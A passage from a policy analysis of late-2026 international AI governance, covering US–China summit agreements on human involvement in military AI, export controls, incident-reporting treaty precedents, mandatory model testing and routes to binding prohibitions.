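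Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest any of the talks have come to a red line. It covers far more decisions than the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision but arguably doesn't control it. In the same week, the US was arguing for voluntary rules at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

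BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails". A financial news site is weak evidence for the terms of a summit, and the phrase is very vague. The report also says Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into its definition.

Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations means that an argument over tariffs could interrupt them. A government that sends an alert reveals what its country's models can do, so each side will be tempted to wait until the news is about to come out anyway. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that an earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

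Chips are the hardest subject. The US kept its export controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed the alerts in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US then tightened the controls shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new curbs will strain relations. The two governments can probably exchange warnings without settling their dispute over export controls. They could hardly agree to limit training without settling it, because inspectors would need to know where each country's chips are, and China would reveal how many it had obtained despite the controls.

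### What would make the promises binding

The Global Call asked governments to have red lines in operation by the end of 2026, or at least to have opened the way to negotiations. With less than four weeks left, none of the documents above does either. The September call comes closest, but it is limited to exploring an institution, which falls well short of negotiating a treaty.

Incident reporting would be the easiest promise to turn into an obligation, because the September call, the Paris declaration and the US–China talks all include some form of it. The precedent is a treaty requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It opened for signature five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and was in force by the end of October. By comparison, nearly five months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in. A similar treaty for AI would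 have to define a serious incident, set a deadline and specify who must be notified. Negotiators could start from the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Governments don't need a treaty to make testing mandatory. The 24 countries that signed one of the autumn statements could each require independent evaluation before a company sells a frontier model there. A developer might give up sales in Iceland, but not in a group of countries that includes Germany, Japan and the UK. The European Commission could also make OpenAI's and Anthropic's Paris commitments on shutdown legally binding in the EU under Article 93, if its inquiries into the two companies lead to formal proceedings and the companies offer those commitments.

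The Council of Europe convention is the obvious place to start for prohibitions on uses of AI. Four more ratifications, including three from the organisation's members, would bring it into force, and the parties could then negotiate a protocol with specific bans. The ozone treaties developed this way. The 1985 Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. A protocol could ban social scoring, but it would be poorly suited to military AI, which the convention doesn't cover, and it wouldn't bind China.

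The UN General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by majority vote, with no risk of a veto. It did so for a ban on nuclear weapons in 2016, and the treaty was adopted the following year, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A treaty against superintelligence would have the same defect if the US and China did not join.

Their bilateral talks therefore matter more than the number of signatures on any declaration. A useful next step would be to publish what Trump and Xi agreed about military decisions, with a definition of human involvement. The two governments could then put the alert channel in writing and test it with exercises. Neither step would require them to stop developing anything, but each would show whether they can agree on what a rule means before they try to agree on a ban.
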